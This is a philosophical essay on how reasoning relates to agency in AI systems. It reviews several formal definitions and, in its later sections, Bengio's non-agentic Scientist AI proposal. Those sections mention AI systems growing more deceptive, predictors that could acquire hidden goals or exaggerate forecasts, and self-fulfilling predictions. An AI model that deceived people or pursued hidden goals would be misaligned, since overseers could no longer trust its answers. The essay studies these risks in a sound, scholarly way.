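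A step is "valid" here if it applies the system's own rules exactly, which is a much weaker requirement than validity in logic. Suppose a system's rules take it from "if it rained, the streets are wet" and "it did not rain" to "the streets are not wet". This is a fallacy, but the step is valid in this sense because it follows the rules. Lawrence and Maasch accept such consequences, and they say that a process could still be valid if the system chose its rules at random. They can therefore easily count fallacies as reasoning, which Wright found difficult.

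Lawrence and Maasch take from Broome the idea that reasoning is an operation governed by rules, but they leave out his requirement that the step seem right to the thinker. This makes it hard for them to exclude association, because any regular process follows some rule. Suppose a depressed man has the rule "whenever you believe that you are having fun, add the belief that the world is full of suffering". By their definition, his gloomy thought is a valid piece of reasoning.

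Lawrence and Maasch use the term "reasoning zombie" for something that superficially behaves like a reasoner but lacks the internal mechanism that validity requires. They take the idea from the philosopher's zombie, which behaves like a conscious person but has no experiences. For example, a program might write "it rained, so the streets are wet" because it has stored that sentence, without applying any rule to the premises. Lawrence and Maasch think that a zombie indistinguishable from a reasoner in all circumstances is purely theoretical, but that imperfect ones already exist. They therefore don't trust a model's chain of thought as evidence of how it got its answer. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports a study in which removing half of the thinking steps barely affected performance.

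### Whether the rules need a reasoner

Lawrence and Maasch define a reasoner separately from reasoning, as a goal-oriented decision-maker that implements it. A reasoner can have parts that they regard as external to the reasoning itself: a function that selects which rule to apply next, a stopping rule that takes the current state as input and outputs 1 when it is time to stop, and a component that records the steps. According to *What is reasoning?*, agency may be involved when the reasoner selects rules, and the stopping rule can encode the reasoner's goal.

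Lawrence and Maasch say that reasoning itself has no goal. They contrast this view with that of Wang and colleagues, who define reasoning as "devising and executing complex goal-oriented action sequences". That definition involves at least minimal agency. It also seems to exclude the rain inference, which is neither complex nor a sequence of actions in any ordinary sense.

Lawrence and Maasch don't keep agency out of their definitions of reasoning as fully as they intend. Their informal definition says that reasoning includes selecting rules, whereas their formal one leaves selection to the reasoner. More seriously, the formal definition introduces Sₜ as "the reasoner's state". They define a reasoner as a goal-oriented decision-maker that implements reasoning, so the formal definition is circular and implies that anything that reasons must have goals.

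Saying "the system's state" instead easily fixes both problems. Lawrence and Maasch would probably accept this, because in their checklist for researchers they distinguish a goal-directed decision-maker from a system "limited to the reasoning procedure itself". That distinction makes sense only if a system can carry out the procedure without being a reasoner in their sense. The word "belief" isn't a problem either, because they use it for whatever the rules produce. In a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, the "belief" is the contents of the tape, the position of the reading head and the machine's internal setting. With this small correction, their definition is separate from all three senses of agency.

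### Reasoning as search

Nwadike and colleagues make stopping part of reasoning. In their formal version, a system starts from an input x and moves through a series of states:

s₁ = f₁(x), s₂ = f₂(s₁), …, sₖ = fₖ(sₖ₋₁)

Each step fₜ depends on the previous state, and the system halts at the first state sₖ that passes the test H(x, sₖ) = 1.

A maze has six rooms. Corridors connect room 1 to rooms 2 and 3, room 2 to room 4, room 3 to room 5, and room 5 to room 6, the exit. A program with a map of the maze starts in room 1. It always moves to the lowest-numbered neighbouring room it hasn't visited, and if there isn't one, it goes back the way it came. Its state has to include the map, its current room, the rooms it has visited and its route.

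| State | Room | Reason for the step | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| s₁ | 1 | start | 0 |
| s₂ | 2 | lowest unvisited neighbour | 0 |
| s₃ | 4 | only unvisited neighbour | 0 |
| s₄ | 2 | dead end, so go back | 0 |
| s₅ | 1 | nothing new here, so go back | 0 |
| s₆ | 3 | only unvisited neighbour | 0 |
| s₇ | 5 | only unvisited neighbour | 0 |
| s₈ | 6 | only unvisited neighbour | 1 |

The program halts after eight states. If there were also a corridor from room 4 to room 6, it would halt after four. The number of steps depends on the maze, and the program can't determine it in advance.

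This is why Nwadike and colleagues care about chains of thought. A language model does a fixed amount of sequential calculation to produce each token, which is a word or part of a word. A model that has to answer immediately can't take more steps when the maze is larger. If it can write down its progress and continue from there, it can take as many steps as it needs, without doing anything in the outside world. Nwadike and colleagues also reject the idea, common among people who work on robots and other agents, that reasoning requires a model of the world. They point out that mathematics and logic puzzles have explicit rules, so you can reason about them without learning how physical things behave.

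Their definition may exclude the rain inference, because going from "p" and "if p, then q" to "q" takes one step and requires no search. Nwadike and colleagues might call this comprehension, their term for giving correct answers by learned associations that survive rewording. They support the distinction with a passage from John Locke, the seventeenth-century philosopher, who says that the mind sees immediately that white is not black but sometimes has to search for intermediate ideas to connect two others. He calls only the search reasoning. This use of the word is defensible, but it would be strange to deny that someone who concludes that the streets are wet has reasoned.

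Lawrence and Maasch allow reasoning to consist of a single step and deny that it must involve search. They quote Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, who said that the same theorem prover can be viewed both as searching for a path from the axioms to a theorem and as reasoning by adding propositions that follow from the axioms. In Simon's words, "Search is centrally concerned with discovery, reasoning with proof."

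### Whether a stopping condition is a goal

The search definition may seem to require minimal agency, since H indicates that the system has reached "the goal". The maze program has representations, because its states stand for rooms and routes, but it is less clear that it has a goal or acts.

Suppose you change the program so that it chooses the next room by rolling a die. It wanders the maze and halts if it reaches room 6. Its next room still depends on which room it is in, and the number of steps still depends on the maze, so it seems to meet the formal conditions. But nothing steers it towards the exit. A system can therefore have a stopping condition without having a goal in the sense that agency requires.

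A program can also stop without succeeding. If you block the corridor to room 6, the original program will visit every room it can reach and end up back in room 1 with nowhere new to go. H could sensibly equal 1 in that case too, so that the program can report that there is no way out. The definition needs a change like this anyway. As it stands, someone who looks for a proof without finding one hasn't reasoned, because the search never reached a state that passed the test. But if H also equals 1 when the system gives up, it no longer marks an outcome that the system favours.

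The exit looks more like a goal if it affects which steps the program takes. A better program might first try the room it estimates is closest to the exit. If you moved the exit, this program would head somewhere else, so it steers towards an outcome. Nwadike and colleagues don't require reasoning to work like this, though much good reasoning probably does.

Even the better program only changes what is in its memory. It seems better to say that the program doesn't act, but that a robot would act if it used the program to drive through a real maze, even though both would find the route in the same way. If updating memory counted as acting, nearly every program would act, and minimal agency would be so easy to have that it would hardly matter whether reasoning requires it. Some philosophers say that working out a route in your head is a mental action, but they usually mean that you are pursuing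 an aim, and a program can update its memory without doing that.

### Thermostats, sorting routines and lookup tables

Both definitions may be too broad. Their omission of agency might explain this, but only if requiring agency would exclude the right things.

A thermostat fits Lawrence and Maasch's definition. Its evidence is a temperature reading, its rule is "heat only if the reading is below 20 degrees", and its "belief" is whether to heat. The thermostat fits Nwadike and colleagues' formula less well, since it never halts for good, but you could describe one period of heating as a search. If the room starts at 17 degrees and warms by half a degree at a time, then after six steps the thermostat reaches a state that passes the test "at least 20". Nwadike and colleagues could reply that their informal definition requires a connection between concepts, and that a thermostat has none.

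Requiring minimal agency would be a bad way to exclude the thermostat, because it might keep the thermostat and exclude a theorem prover. The thermostat has a target, registers the temperature, and turns on the heating because of what it registers. People disagree about whether this amounts to having a goal and a representation, but the thermostat seems at least as good a candidate for minimal agency as the theorem prover, which has no effect on its surroundings. Requiring intentional agency would exclude both, so it wouldn't help anyone who wants to keep the theorem prover.

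A sorting routine is a harder case. Given the list 3, 1, 2, a simple routine compares neighbouring numbers and swaps them if they are in the wrong order, giving 1, 3, 2 and then 1, 2, 3. It goes through the list again, finds nothing to swap and stops. If the list is already in order, the routine stops after one pass. Each step and the stopping time depend on the current state, so both definitions seem to include the routine. Lawrence and Maasch explicitly include fixed algorithms.

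Requiring states that are true or false excludes the sorting routine, because the list 3, 1, 2 isn't a claim and rearranging it isn't drawing a conclusion. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum require states with a sentence-like structure and a logical rule, which together would exclude both the thermostat and the sorting routine but keep the theorem prover. Neither requirement involves agency, but they make reasoning narrower than many AI researchers want, since a neural network's internal states may not have a sentence-like structure.

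The philosopher Ned Block imagined the most famous lookup table in 1981. As Millière and Buckner (2024) explain in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, a large and clever team writes down in advance an answer to anything a judge could ask. The machine, now usually called Blockhead, finds the question and gives the stored answer. It behaves just like an intelligent adult, but because it only looks up its answers, most philosophers agree that it isn't intelligent.

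Nwadike and colleagues can exclude Blockhead because it looks up each answer in one step, however hard the question is. They would call this memorisation, which typically works only if the question stays nearly the same. They add that a system can move from one category to another as it gains experience. A model that has seen three school mathematics problems of a certain type may have to reason to solve the fourth, but after seeing ten thousand, it may solve the next by completing a familiar pattern.

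Unlike Blockhead, some tables would pass Nwadike and colleagues' test. If you wrote the maze program as a table that lists the next state for every possible state, the table wouldn't contain the route, and the system would still have to go from state to state to find it. That seems the right result. Blockhead fails because it skips the steps, and you can explain that without mentioning its goals.

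Blockhead is a harder case for Lawrence and Maasch. They count any function from beliefs and evidence to beliefs as a local rule, and "give the answer stored next to this question" is such a function. Blockhead applies it exactly, so its steps count as valid. This is awkward because they introduced zombies partly to distinguish reasoning from memorisation. They admit that a program that answers "4" to every question meets their definition "vacuously", and say that meeting it isn't always meaningful.

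Their best response is that a researcher has to say in advance which rules a system is supposed to apply. A table that gives "12" for 7 + 5 isn't applying the rules of addition, so it is a zombie if someone claims that it adds. This also explains how a machine can make a mistake. If a calculator gives "13" for 7 + 5 because of a faulty chip, it is still applying the rule its circuits embody exactly, and its answer is wrong only because it was supposed to add.

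This does bring agents back, but they are the people who decide what the calculator is for. The calculator itself doesn't need goals. Someone could insist that a real reasoner must set its own standard, which would probably bring back something like Broome's requirement that each step seem right to the thinker. But a definition can exclude thermostats, sorting routines and Blockhead without requiring reasoners to set their own standards.

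### Language models as Markov kernels

Bertram Højer's *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* argues that researchers should mostly stop using the word "reasoning" for what language models do. The paper traces how the word spread in language research, then proposes describing a language model as a Markov kernel, a function κ that takes a text x and gives the probability of each possible next token. These probabilities depend only on x, not on anything that came before it.

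Højer then asks how well such a function respects logic. Suppose a model reads "It rained last night. If it rained, the streets are wet. So the streets are". You then swap the first two sentences, which makes no difference to what follows from them. The probabilities might look like this:

| Next word | Original order | Sentences swapped |
|---|---|---|
| wet | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| dry | 0.02 | 0.07 |
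| anything else | 0.01 | 0.03 |

Højer's first measure, transformation invariance, is how little the probabilities change when you change the text in ways that preserve its logic. For every such change t, the distance between κ(·|x) and κ(·|t(x)) must be no more than a small number, ε. He defines this distance as half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities. If we treat "anything else" as one word, the distance is half of 0.07 + 0.05 + 0.02, which is 0.07, so ε has to be at least 0.07 for this model.

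His other measure, inferential invariance, is how reliably the model draws a conclusion y that follows from x by some rule. It requires that κ(y|x) ≥ 1 − δ, where δ is another small number. With the original order, δ could be as low as 0.03, but it has to be at least 0.10 for the requirement to also hold when you swap the sentences. For a perfectly logical system, ε and δ would both be zero.

Højer argues that nothing in a language model's basic training makes either number zero. Training rewards the model for matching the probabilities in its data. If the data are full of good arguments, the model will pick up regularities that resemble logic, but it doesn't apply logic as such. Since the usual definitions describe reasoning as thinking logically and systematically, he concludes that language models don't reason. He suggests calling what they do "inference", which statisticians use to mean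 generalising from a sample and machine-learning researchers use to mean prediction. He thinks this word is better defined and has fewer psychological connotations.

The weakest part of this argument is the idea that describing a model as a Markov kernel helps to show that it doesn't reason. Millière and Buckner call this kind of mistake the redescription fallacy. Describing a piano as hammers hitting strings doesn't show that it can't produce harmony, unless you also show that hammers hitting strings can't produce it. The maze program is a Markov kernel too, because each of its states determines the next one, which therefore has a probability of 1. So is a theorem prover, if its state includes everything it has derived. If being a Markov kernel ruled out reasoning, no program of this kind could reason, however logical it was.

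Lawrence and Maasch give next-word prediction as an example of valid reasoning. Their simple predictor looks only at the previous word and chooses the word that most often follows it in its data. If "are" occurs 100 times and "wet" follows it 30 times, more often than any other word, the predictor gives "wet" a probability of 0.3 and chooses it. Its steps are valid because it applies its rules exactly. But it would also choose "wet" after "It did not rain, so the streets are". If this is reasoning, it is only about which words usually follow others. Højer is right that such a system isn't reasoning about rain, but that is because of how it processes the text, and a much more complicated kernel might process it differently.

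Højer's point about training is better, but it doesn't settle the matter either. Downes, Forber and Grzankowski (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, accept that engineers train language models to predict the next token, but argue that the models do more than this. A system can acquire a way of working things out because doing so helps it predict. Whether a particular model has done so depends on its internal workings, which we can't determine from a description of its training.

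Failures of invariance are more direct evidence, because a system that applied a logical rule exactly wouldn't be affected by the order of the premises. Bhatt (2025), in *Necessary-But-Not-Sufficient Benchmarks*, goes further and says that a system reasons about a type of problem only if it correctly solves every logically equivalent version of a problem. This is too strict. People often get a problem right in one form and wrong in another, and we still say that they reason, though imperfectly. Perfect invariance isn't enough for reasoning either. A program that always answers "4" has an ε of zero, and a version of Blockhead with an entry for every wording could have an ε and a δ of zero. Højer says that his measures would show only how stable a model is.

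*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) considers two strategies for denying that language models have mental states, one based on how fragile their abilities are and the other on where their behaviour comes from. It argues that neither is decisive and that both tend to assume what they are supposed to prove. Højer uses versions of both. To conclude that a model doesn't reason, he has to assume that reasoning can't consist of learned regularities that are only approximately logical. Some philosophers, such as Kornblith, would reject that assumption.

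None of Højer's formulas includes goals or actions, so defining reasoning as a high degree of invariance would separate it from agency. He objects to calling language models reasoners on the grounds that they don't think logically, and he could make the same objection to a model that was clearly an agent. He suggests the word "inference" instead, which works better in statistics than in philosophy. Boghossian believes that inference itself requires an agent, so the change of word wouldn't address his concern.

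### Agentic reasoning

In their survey of "agentic reasoning", Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026) connect reasoning with agency much more closely. They describe reasoning as the central mechanism of intelligent agents, covering planning, using tools, searching, learning from feedback and working with other agents. They contrast this with ordinary language-model reasoning, which they call passive. An ordinary model responds to a fixed prompt, whereas an agentic system has an explicit goal, keeps track of its situation and changes what it does when it gets new information.

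*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) separates embodied from non-embodied reasoning. Embodied reasoning depends on interacting with a physical environment and includes goal-directed behaviour. Non-embodied reasoning doesn't require physical interaction and includes logic and mathematics.

Liu and colleagues also give a formal model. At each moment the agent has a history h of what it has observed, thought and done. It produces a thought z and then an action a, with probabilities

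π(z, a | h) = π_reason(z | h) × π_exec(a | h, z)

Suppose that when you remember last night's rain, there is a 90% chance you will think "the streets are wet", and if you do, an 80% chance you will put on boots. The chance you will do both is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%. The whole agent aims to get as much reward as possible over time, with later rewards counting for less.

This formula would be true even if a single mechanism produced both your thought and your choice of boots, because the probability of two things always equals the probability of one multiplied by the probability of the other given the first. So it doesn't prove that reasoning and acting are separate parts of an agent. But it does show that you can specify the thinking without specifying the acting. If you leave out π_exec and remove the actions from the history, you still have something that goes from observations to thoughts. Liu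 and colleagues would call this ordinary language-model reasoning, and they say that such models already reason well in areas like mathematics. So they don't think that all reasoning is agentic, since the word "agentic" would then be unnecessary.

They do say that agentic systems "reason through action", which suggests that some actions are part of reasoning. For example, a model might write a short program to check a calculation, run it and use the result. Running the program could count as a step in the model's reasoning, like doing long division on paper. Alternatively, since Lawrence and Maasch allow a system to gain evidence by interacting with its environment, running the program could count as an action that provides new evidence. On that view, the reasoning is what the model does with the result, and it would be the same if someone else had run the program and given the model the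 output.

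## Agents that do not reason, and reasoners designed not to be agents

Reasoning and agency are each sometimes defined without the other. Under such definitions of agency, there could be agents that never reason. Philosophers have described simple machines that seem to be examples. Some AI researchers want to build the opposite, a system that reasons very well but isn't an agent.

### A robot that sets bottles upright

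The philosopher Philip Pettit illustrates agency with a robot that moves among objects on a surface. When it finds a bottle on its side, it rolls up to it, grips it and levers it upright. The bottles vary in size, shape and position, so the robot has to register where each one is and adjust its movements. It therefore has the goal that the bottles stand upright, and it acts on that goal in light of its representations of them, which is all that minimal agency requires.

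In bad light the robot might register a bottle in the wrong place, which Pettit counts as a failure of epistemic rationality. Or it might locate the bottle correctly and then knock it onto the floor, which is a failure of practical rationality. If the robot usually avoids both failures, it is rational in a modest sense. But its engineers designed it to be rational, and it does nothing to make itself more rational.

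Pettit thinks of reasoning as something an agent does to become more rational. Suppose you believe that it rained last night, that if it rained the streets are wet, and that the streets are dry. You can ask yourself whether all three beliefs could be true, see that they couldn't, and look for one to give up. To do this, you need beliefs about your own beliefs as well as about rain and streets. The robot represents bottles but not its own representations, so it can't check whether they are consistent.

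On this account, whatever reasons must be an agent, because reasoning is the pursuit of an aim, but agents needn't reason. The account fits Boghossian's fully explicit reasoning well. But other definitions might count the robot as reasoning if it works out from a camera image where the neck of the bottle is, and from that how far to extend its arm. Lawrence and Maasch would call this reasoning, since the robot applies rules to evidence and gets new "beliefs". Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum probably wouldn't, because camera images and arm positions needn't be structured like sentences.

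Wiring the robot's sensors directly to its motors might remove the calculations, but the simpler the robot is, the harder it is to claim that it represents bottles at all. If representing something involved drawing conclusions from evidence, even minimal agency would require a little reasoning. The robot is a convincing example of a non-reasoning agent only if reasoning requires more than deriving new information from existing information.

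### Why a group might have to reason

Pettit thinks groups of people can be agents too, but it is harder for a group to be rational. Suppose three judges vote on whether there was a valid contract (p), whether the defendant broke it (q), and whether both are true (p and q). The defendant is liable only if both are true.

| | p | q | p and q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | yes | no | no |
| Judge B | no | yes | no |
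| Judge C | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes (2–1) | yes (2–1) | no (2–1) |

Each judge is consistent, but the court accepts p, accepts q and rejects "p and q". Each judge could accept both p and q, only p, only q, or neither, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible combinations of the three judges' views. Six of these, or about 9%, lead to this conflict.

The court has to resolve the conflict, because it must decide whether the defendant should pay. Voting more carefully wouldn't help, since none of the judges has made a mistake. They could vote only on p and q and let the verdict follow, but then the court would find the defendant liable even though two of the three judges disagree. Or they could vote only on the verdict, but then the court would find the defendant not liable even though majorities accept both of the claims that make a defendant liable.

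Pettit concludes that a group needs reasoning to be a coherent agent. Majority voting can't guarantee that a group's views will stay consistent as it votes on more and more connected questions. The members therefore have to notice when a new vote conflicts with what the group has already accepted, ask which view the group should give up, and revise it. They have to keep doing this, whereas the robot's engineers can make it rational in advance.

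This is a good argument that such groups need a way to handle conflicts, but it is less clear that they have to reason. The court could use a program that always derives the verdict from the votes on p and q. The court would then be consistent about these three claims by design, like the robot. Pettit's best response is that a sensible group will sometimes want to reconsider p instead of accepting a verdict that most of its members reject, and a fixed rule can't determine when it should do so.

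The argument also raises a puzzle about whether reasoning or agency comes first. If a group becomes an agent only by reasoning, it seems that it must reason before it is an agent, but Pettit thinks reasoning is something agents do. The easiest solution is that the group's members, who are already agents, do the reasoning at first. The group's agency would then depend on somebody's reasoning, but not necessarily the group's own.

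### Agency without intelligence

The philosopher Luciano Floridi (2023), in *AI as Agency Without Intelligence*, argues that language models also separate agency from intelligence. According to the summary in Moritz College of Law's *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, he holds that AI systems solve problems and affect what happens without any understanding, intention or genuine reasoning. He concludes that people have always been wrong to assume that acting intelligently requires being intelligent. Floridi denies that AI systems have intentions, so he can't mean intentional agency. He seems to mean something like the ability to act successfully.

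In *The unintelligent agency of generative AI*, Carrigan (2023) discusses Floridi's claim that ChatGPT can learn and improve its behaviour without having to be intelligent. Carrigan objects that ChatGPT isn't a free-standing system, because people had to rate its answers and engineers had to use the ratings to adjust it. If the agent is this whole arrangement, it includes many intelligent people, and nobody has separated its agency from intelligence.

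Carrigan's objection is strong as a point about how ChatGPT improves but weaker as a point about what a finished model does, since the model can answer questions when none of those people are around. Pettit's robot also needed intelligent engineers, but that doesn't make them part of the robot. More basically, Floridi's claim is hard to assess without knowing what agency is. Rovira (2023), in *agency & intelligence*, likes the article but wishes it had included a definition.

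*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) offers one that is meant to be independent of intelligence. It measures agency along three dimensions:

- Preference rigidity is how consistently a system keeps the same preferences from one task to another.
- Independent operation is how far it can get without asking people for help.
- Goal persistence is how well it keeps pursuing a goal when it meets obstacles.

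None of these mentions reasoning, but the details involve some. Under this definition, a system operates independently by making reasonable assumptions from the information it has, and persists by changing its strategy when the first one fails. A machine that kept pushing against a locked door would not be persistent in this sense. So the definition may depend on intelligence more than it appears to.

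*Active Inference* (2026) uses a deliberately more demanding definition of agency, as the capacity for actions that are intentional, rational, and explainable by the agent's mental states. How rational an agent is depends on how well it derives consequences from its model of the world. Deriving consequences sounds much like reasoning, so on this definition an agent that never reasoned would be a marginal case at best.

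### The three pillars of agency

Rovira also wonders whether there could be intelligence without agency. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, argue that there could, and that it would be safer to build than the agents AI companies are working on. Yoshua Bengio, who leads the project, is one of the pioneers of modern AI. He and his colleagues say that agency rests on three pillars, each of which comes in degrees:

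- Affordances are the actions open to a system, and so the changes it could make in the world.
- Goal-directedness is a tendency to prefer one outcome to another, all else being equal. A chess program, for example, prefers winning to losing.
- Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and use it, which includes the ability to reason.

Bengio and colleagues define reasoning as combining pieces of knowledge to make predictions or take actions. By this definition, if you combine what you know about last night's rain with what you know about streets and predict that the streets are wet, you have reasoned, even if you do nothing about it. Planning is the kind of reasoning that predicts which actions would be most successful.

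An agent in the full sense needs all three pillars. Reasoning is part of the third, so every agent in this sense reasons. But a system that reasons isn't necessarily an agent, because it could have no goals or be unable to act.

Bengio and colleagues give the example of a person with locked-in syndrome, who is intelligent but completely paralysed and therefore has no affordances. On their definition, this person reasons without being an agent. Most philosophers would resist this, because someone who can't move can still decide to add up some numbers, which is a mental action. So the example separates reasoning only from agency in the outside world, and separating it from agency altogether would require a reasoner without goals.

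Training can bias a program's estimates without giving it a goal. Suppose a program estimates the chance that it rained overnight, and the evidence makes rain exactly 50% likely. Ordinary training penalises the program more heavily the lower the probability it gave to the truth, so the best answer is 50%. If engineers double the penalty for mistakes about rainy nights, the best answer becomes (2 × 0.5) ÷ (2 × 0.5 + 0.5), or about 67%. Bengio and colleagues say that the program with the extra weight has a preference, while the ordinary one doesn't. They are right that the extra weight is arbitrary, but it doesn't make the program try to bring rain about.

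Bengio's talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (2025) describes agency in a way that is closer to steering. It treats a system as agentic to the extent that it reliably achieves its goals despite bad luck and even opponents. Suppose that only 1 in 100 possible moves in Go is good enough, and that you have to make about 100 moves. If you moved at random, your chance of playing a winning game would be 0.01¹⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰. Picking out something that improbable takes about 664 bits of information, and Bengio proposes using this number as a score for agency, on which the laws of physics would get zero.

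This score depends only on success, not on reasoning. A huge table that stored a good reply to every position would win just as reliably as a player who thought about each move, so it would get the same score. Bengio's two descriptions therefore differ on whether agents have to reason, because only the three pillars require intelligence.

### An AI that answers with probabilities

Bengio and colleagues propose a system called Scientist AI, modelled on an idealised theoretical scientist who tries to understand the world but doesn't try to change it. Bengio presents it in *Avoiding Uncontrolled Agency with the Scientist AI* as a response to AI systems becoming more deceptive as they get better at reasoning and planning.

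The system has two parts. A world model produces theories that could explain the data and gives each one a probability. An inference machine then takes a question and a possible answer, and uses the theories to give the probability that the answer is correct.

Suppose you ask the system for the probability that it rained last night, given that the street is wet this morning. On one theory, only rain makes this street wet. On another, the council also washes it on some nights. After taking the wet street into account, the system gives the first theory a probability of 60% and the second 40%. If only rain makes the street wet, it certainly rained. If the council washes it too, the chance that it rained is, say, 30%. Its answer is therefore 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.3, or 72%.

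The data will include many things that people have said, some of which are false. If a weather site reports that it rained, the system records only that the site reported rain. It treats actual rain as one possible explanation, and the site forgetting to update yesterday's page as another. Bengio and colleagues hope that this will let you ask the system what is true, whereas an ordinary language model might tell you what a person would say.

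This system would reason by most of the definitions that don't mention agency. It combines pieces of knowledge to reach conclusions, and it can spend longer on a hard question by producing arguments and checking how probable each step is. Boghossian would deny that it reasons, because nobody could hold it responsible for its conclusions, but he would say the same about any machine.

### Why the system might have no goals

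Bengio and colleagues give several reasons for thinking that Scientist AI would have no goals. One is that it cannot choose its answers. Given the data and the system's starting assumptions, 72% is the only correct answer to the question about rain. An umbrella seller might prefer to say 90%, but perfect training would prevent such preferences from affecting the answer. A real neural network would only approximate the correct answer, so it could still make errors.

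Another reason is that engineers would train the system on a fixed set of data and never reward it for the effects of its answers. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, call this consequence-invariance. If an umbrella company tried out several forecasting programs and kept whichever one led to the most umbrella sales, it might well end up with a program that exaggerates the chance of rain, even if nobody had asked for one. Consequence-invariant training rules out this sort of selection.

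The system would also start afresh with each question, so it couldn't carry a plan over to the next. It would prefer simpler theories, which should count against theories that contain hidden instructions. Each extra bit in a theory halves its initial probability, so ten extra bits make it 1,024 times less probable. This preference for simplicity is the weakest of the reasons, because a goal could also arise in the neural network that does the calculations, without being part of any theory. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues said that this whole problem needed more research.

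A system with the goal of maximising its long-term accuracy could benefit from making the world more predictable, and Bengio and colleagues accept that such a system would be dangerous. Theirs would instead learn to fit data that it can't change. It seems reasonable to say that their system would be accurate without having accuracy as a goal, just as a map can be accurate without having goals.

Predictions that make themselves true are harder to deal with. Suppose the system announced a 5% chance that a bank would fail. Customers would stay calm, and 5% would be about right. If it announced 90%, they would rush to withdraw their money, and 90% would be about right. Either answer would be accurate, so the system can't choose between them on accuracy alone. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues suggested asking the system what would happen if nobody saw its answer. In 2026 Bengio and colleagues proposed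 that outside software should choose between such answers, using criteria that people can inspect. Under both proposals, the system avoids choosing which outcome to bring about.

In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues also prove a limit on how likely training is to produce a dangerous predictor. They group possible predictors by how far they are from the ideal one. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C is the most that training could multiply that share. The chance of getting a dangerous predictor is then at most C × R. For example, if at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous in any group, and training makes dangerous ones at most a thousand times more common, the chance is at most one in a million.

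These numbers are illustrative, and the proof doesn't supply real ones. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would take many errors that fit together, just as winning at Go takes many good moves, and that C is small because consequence-invariant training never searches for such errors, though it might favour them by accident. Both arguments are plausible and testable. But the proof is about danger, not agency. A predictor that had learned a harmless goal wouldn't count as dangerous, so even a very small C × R wouldn't show that the predictor had no goals.

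### Turning a predictor into an agent

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that somebody could turn Scientist AI into an agent. You would only need to keep asking it what would achieve some goal, carry out its answers and tell it what happened.

For example, you could connect the predictor to Pettit's robot. Before each movement, a simple program queries the predictor for the probability that the bottle will end up standing if the robot grips it by the neck, grips it by the base, or pushes it. The predictor returns 70%, 40% and 5%, so the program makes the robot grip the neck. If the bottle slips, the program includes this in its next query. The robot now has a goal, represents its surroundings, and acts on the goal in light of what it represents, but the predictor has not changed.

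It seems better to say that the predictor has become part of an agent than that it was one all along. Your visual system doesn't become an agent because you use it to cross the road. The example does show that whether a system is an agent can depend on what people connect it to, though its reasoning may depend only on what happens inside it.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher who has written about the future of AI, divides agency into four parts, which are goals, awareness of one's situation, the capacity to make plans, and the capacity to carry them out. One person usually has all four, but different people or systems can supply different parts. If you drive somewhere with Google Maps, you choose the destination and turn the wheel while the app plans the route. A doctor who treats a patient in a coma supplies nearly everything except the goals, which come from the patient's wishes.

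On this picture, reasoning belongs mainly to awareness and planning. You can think of planning capacity as a function that takes a goal and a situation and returns an action. Google Maps can plan a route to the airport or the dentist without wanting to go to either. People can also plan for goals they don't share. To protect your house, you might work out how a burglar would get in.

But you are an agent while you do this, with your own goal of keeping burglars out. The app is a better example of planning without goals, although it plans only one kind of thing. Nobody knows whether a system could plan well for almost any goal without picking up goals of its own along the way. People have a similar worry about human advisers, who may have conflicts of interest. The division shows that planning and having a goal are different jobs, but not that engineers can always build something that does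 only one of them.

### Whether good reasoning requires choices

Arbital's *Advanced nonagent*, an encyclopedia entry on AI alignment, explains why an AI designed to reason without being an agent might be "safe but useless." A standard agent observes the world, models it, forecasts the results of different actions, chooses an action and carries it out. An AI that only estimates probabilities leaves out the last two steps. But it may then be unable to choose what to think about next, because that is also a choice between actions based on their likely results.

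This is a serious objection, because there are usually far too many things to think about when solving a hard problem. A mathematician who wants to prove a theorem could look at small cases, assume the opposite and look for a contradiction, or try to adapt an older proof. Someone who couldn't tell which of these was promising would rarely prove anything difficult.

Scientist AI has a way to make such choices. In the 2026 design, a part called the Explainer suggests statements that might help with a question, such as a sketch of a proof. The predictor then estimates how probable each statement is and uses the results to improve its answer. LawZero, the nonprofit Bengio founded to develop Scientist AI, describes this on its *Research* page as a generator whose suggestions are assessed by a neutral estimator. The Explainer learns which suggestions tend to improve predictions, and this guides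 its search.

A defender of Arbital's view could reply that the Explainer is then choosing thoughts for their results, as an agent does. This objection has some merit, because the Explainer favours some results over others, and if it steers towards them, it has at least a simple goal. But that goal is a better answer to the present question, and the Explainer changes only the system's own calculations, like the maze program that first tries the room closest to the exit. If this counts as agency, strong reasoning probably requires agency, but the objection doesn't show that strong reasoning requires steering events outside the system.

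Bengio and colleagues concede that some thinking, such as creative thought, may need agency. They would put this agency in separate software whose goals people can read, and have the predictor check what the software proposes. Their proposal therefore separates the part that has to make honest predictions from any part that has to act, but it may not be a complete reasoner without agency.

Another criticism is that a scientist has to go out and investigate. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that an AI that isn't allowed to explore will always be behind one that is, and that nobody can work out what causes what from observation alone. For example, seeing people carry umbrellas on days when the streets are wet doesn't tell you whether rain explains both or umbrellas somehow make streets wet. To find out, you need to make assumptions about causes or do an experiment, such as handing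 out umbrellas on a dry day.

One reader replied that useful assumptions are easy to find. For instance, causes generally come before effects, and people are usually right when they describe one thing as causing another. The critic answered that a system relying on what people have written would be an index of existing knowledge, not a scientist. But people also write down the results of their experiments, so although someone has to act, it doesn't have to be the reasoner. If you read that someone handed out umbrellas on a dry day and the streets stayed dry, you can draw the same conclusion as the person who handed them out.

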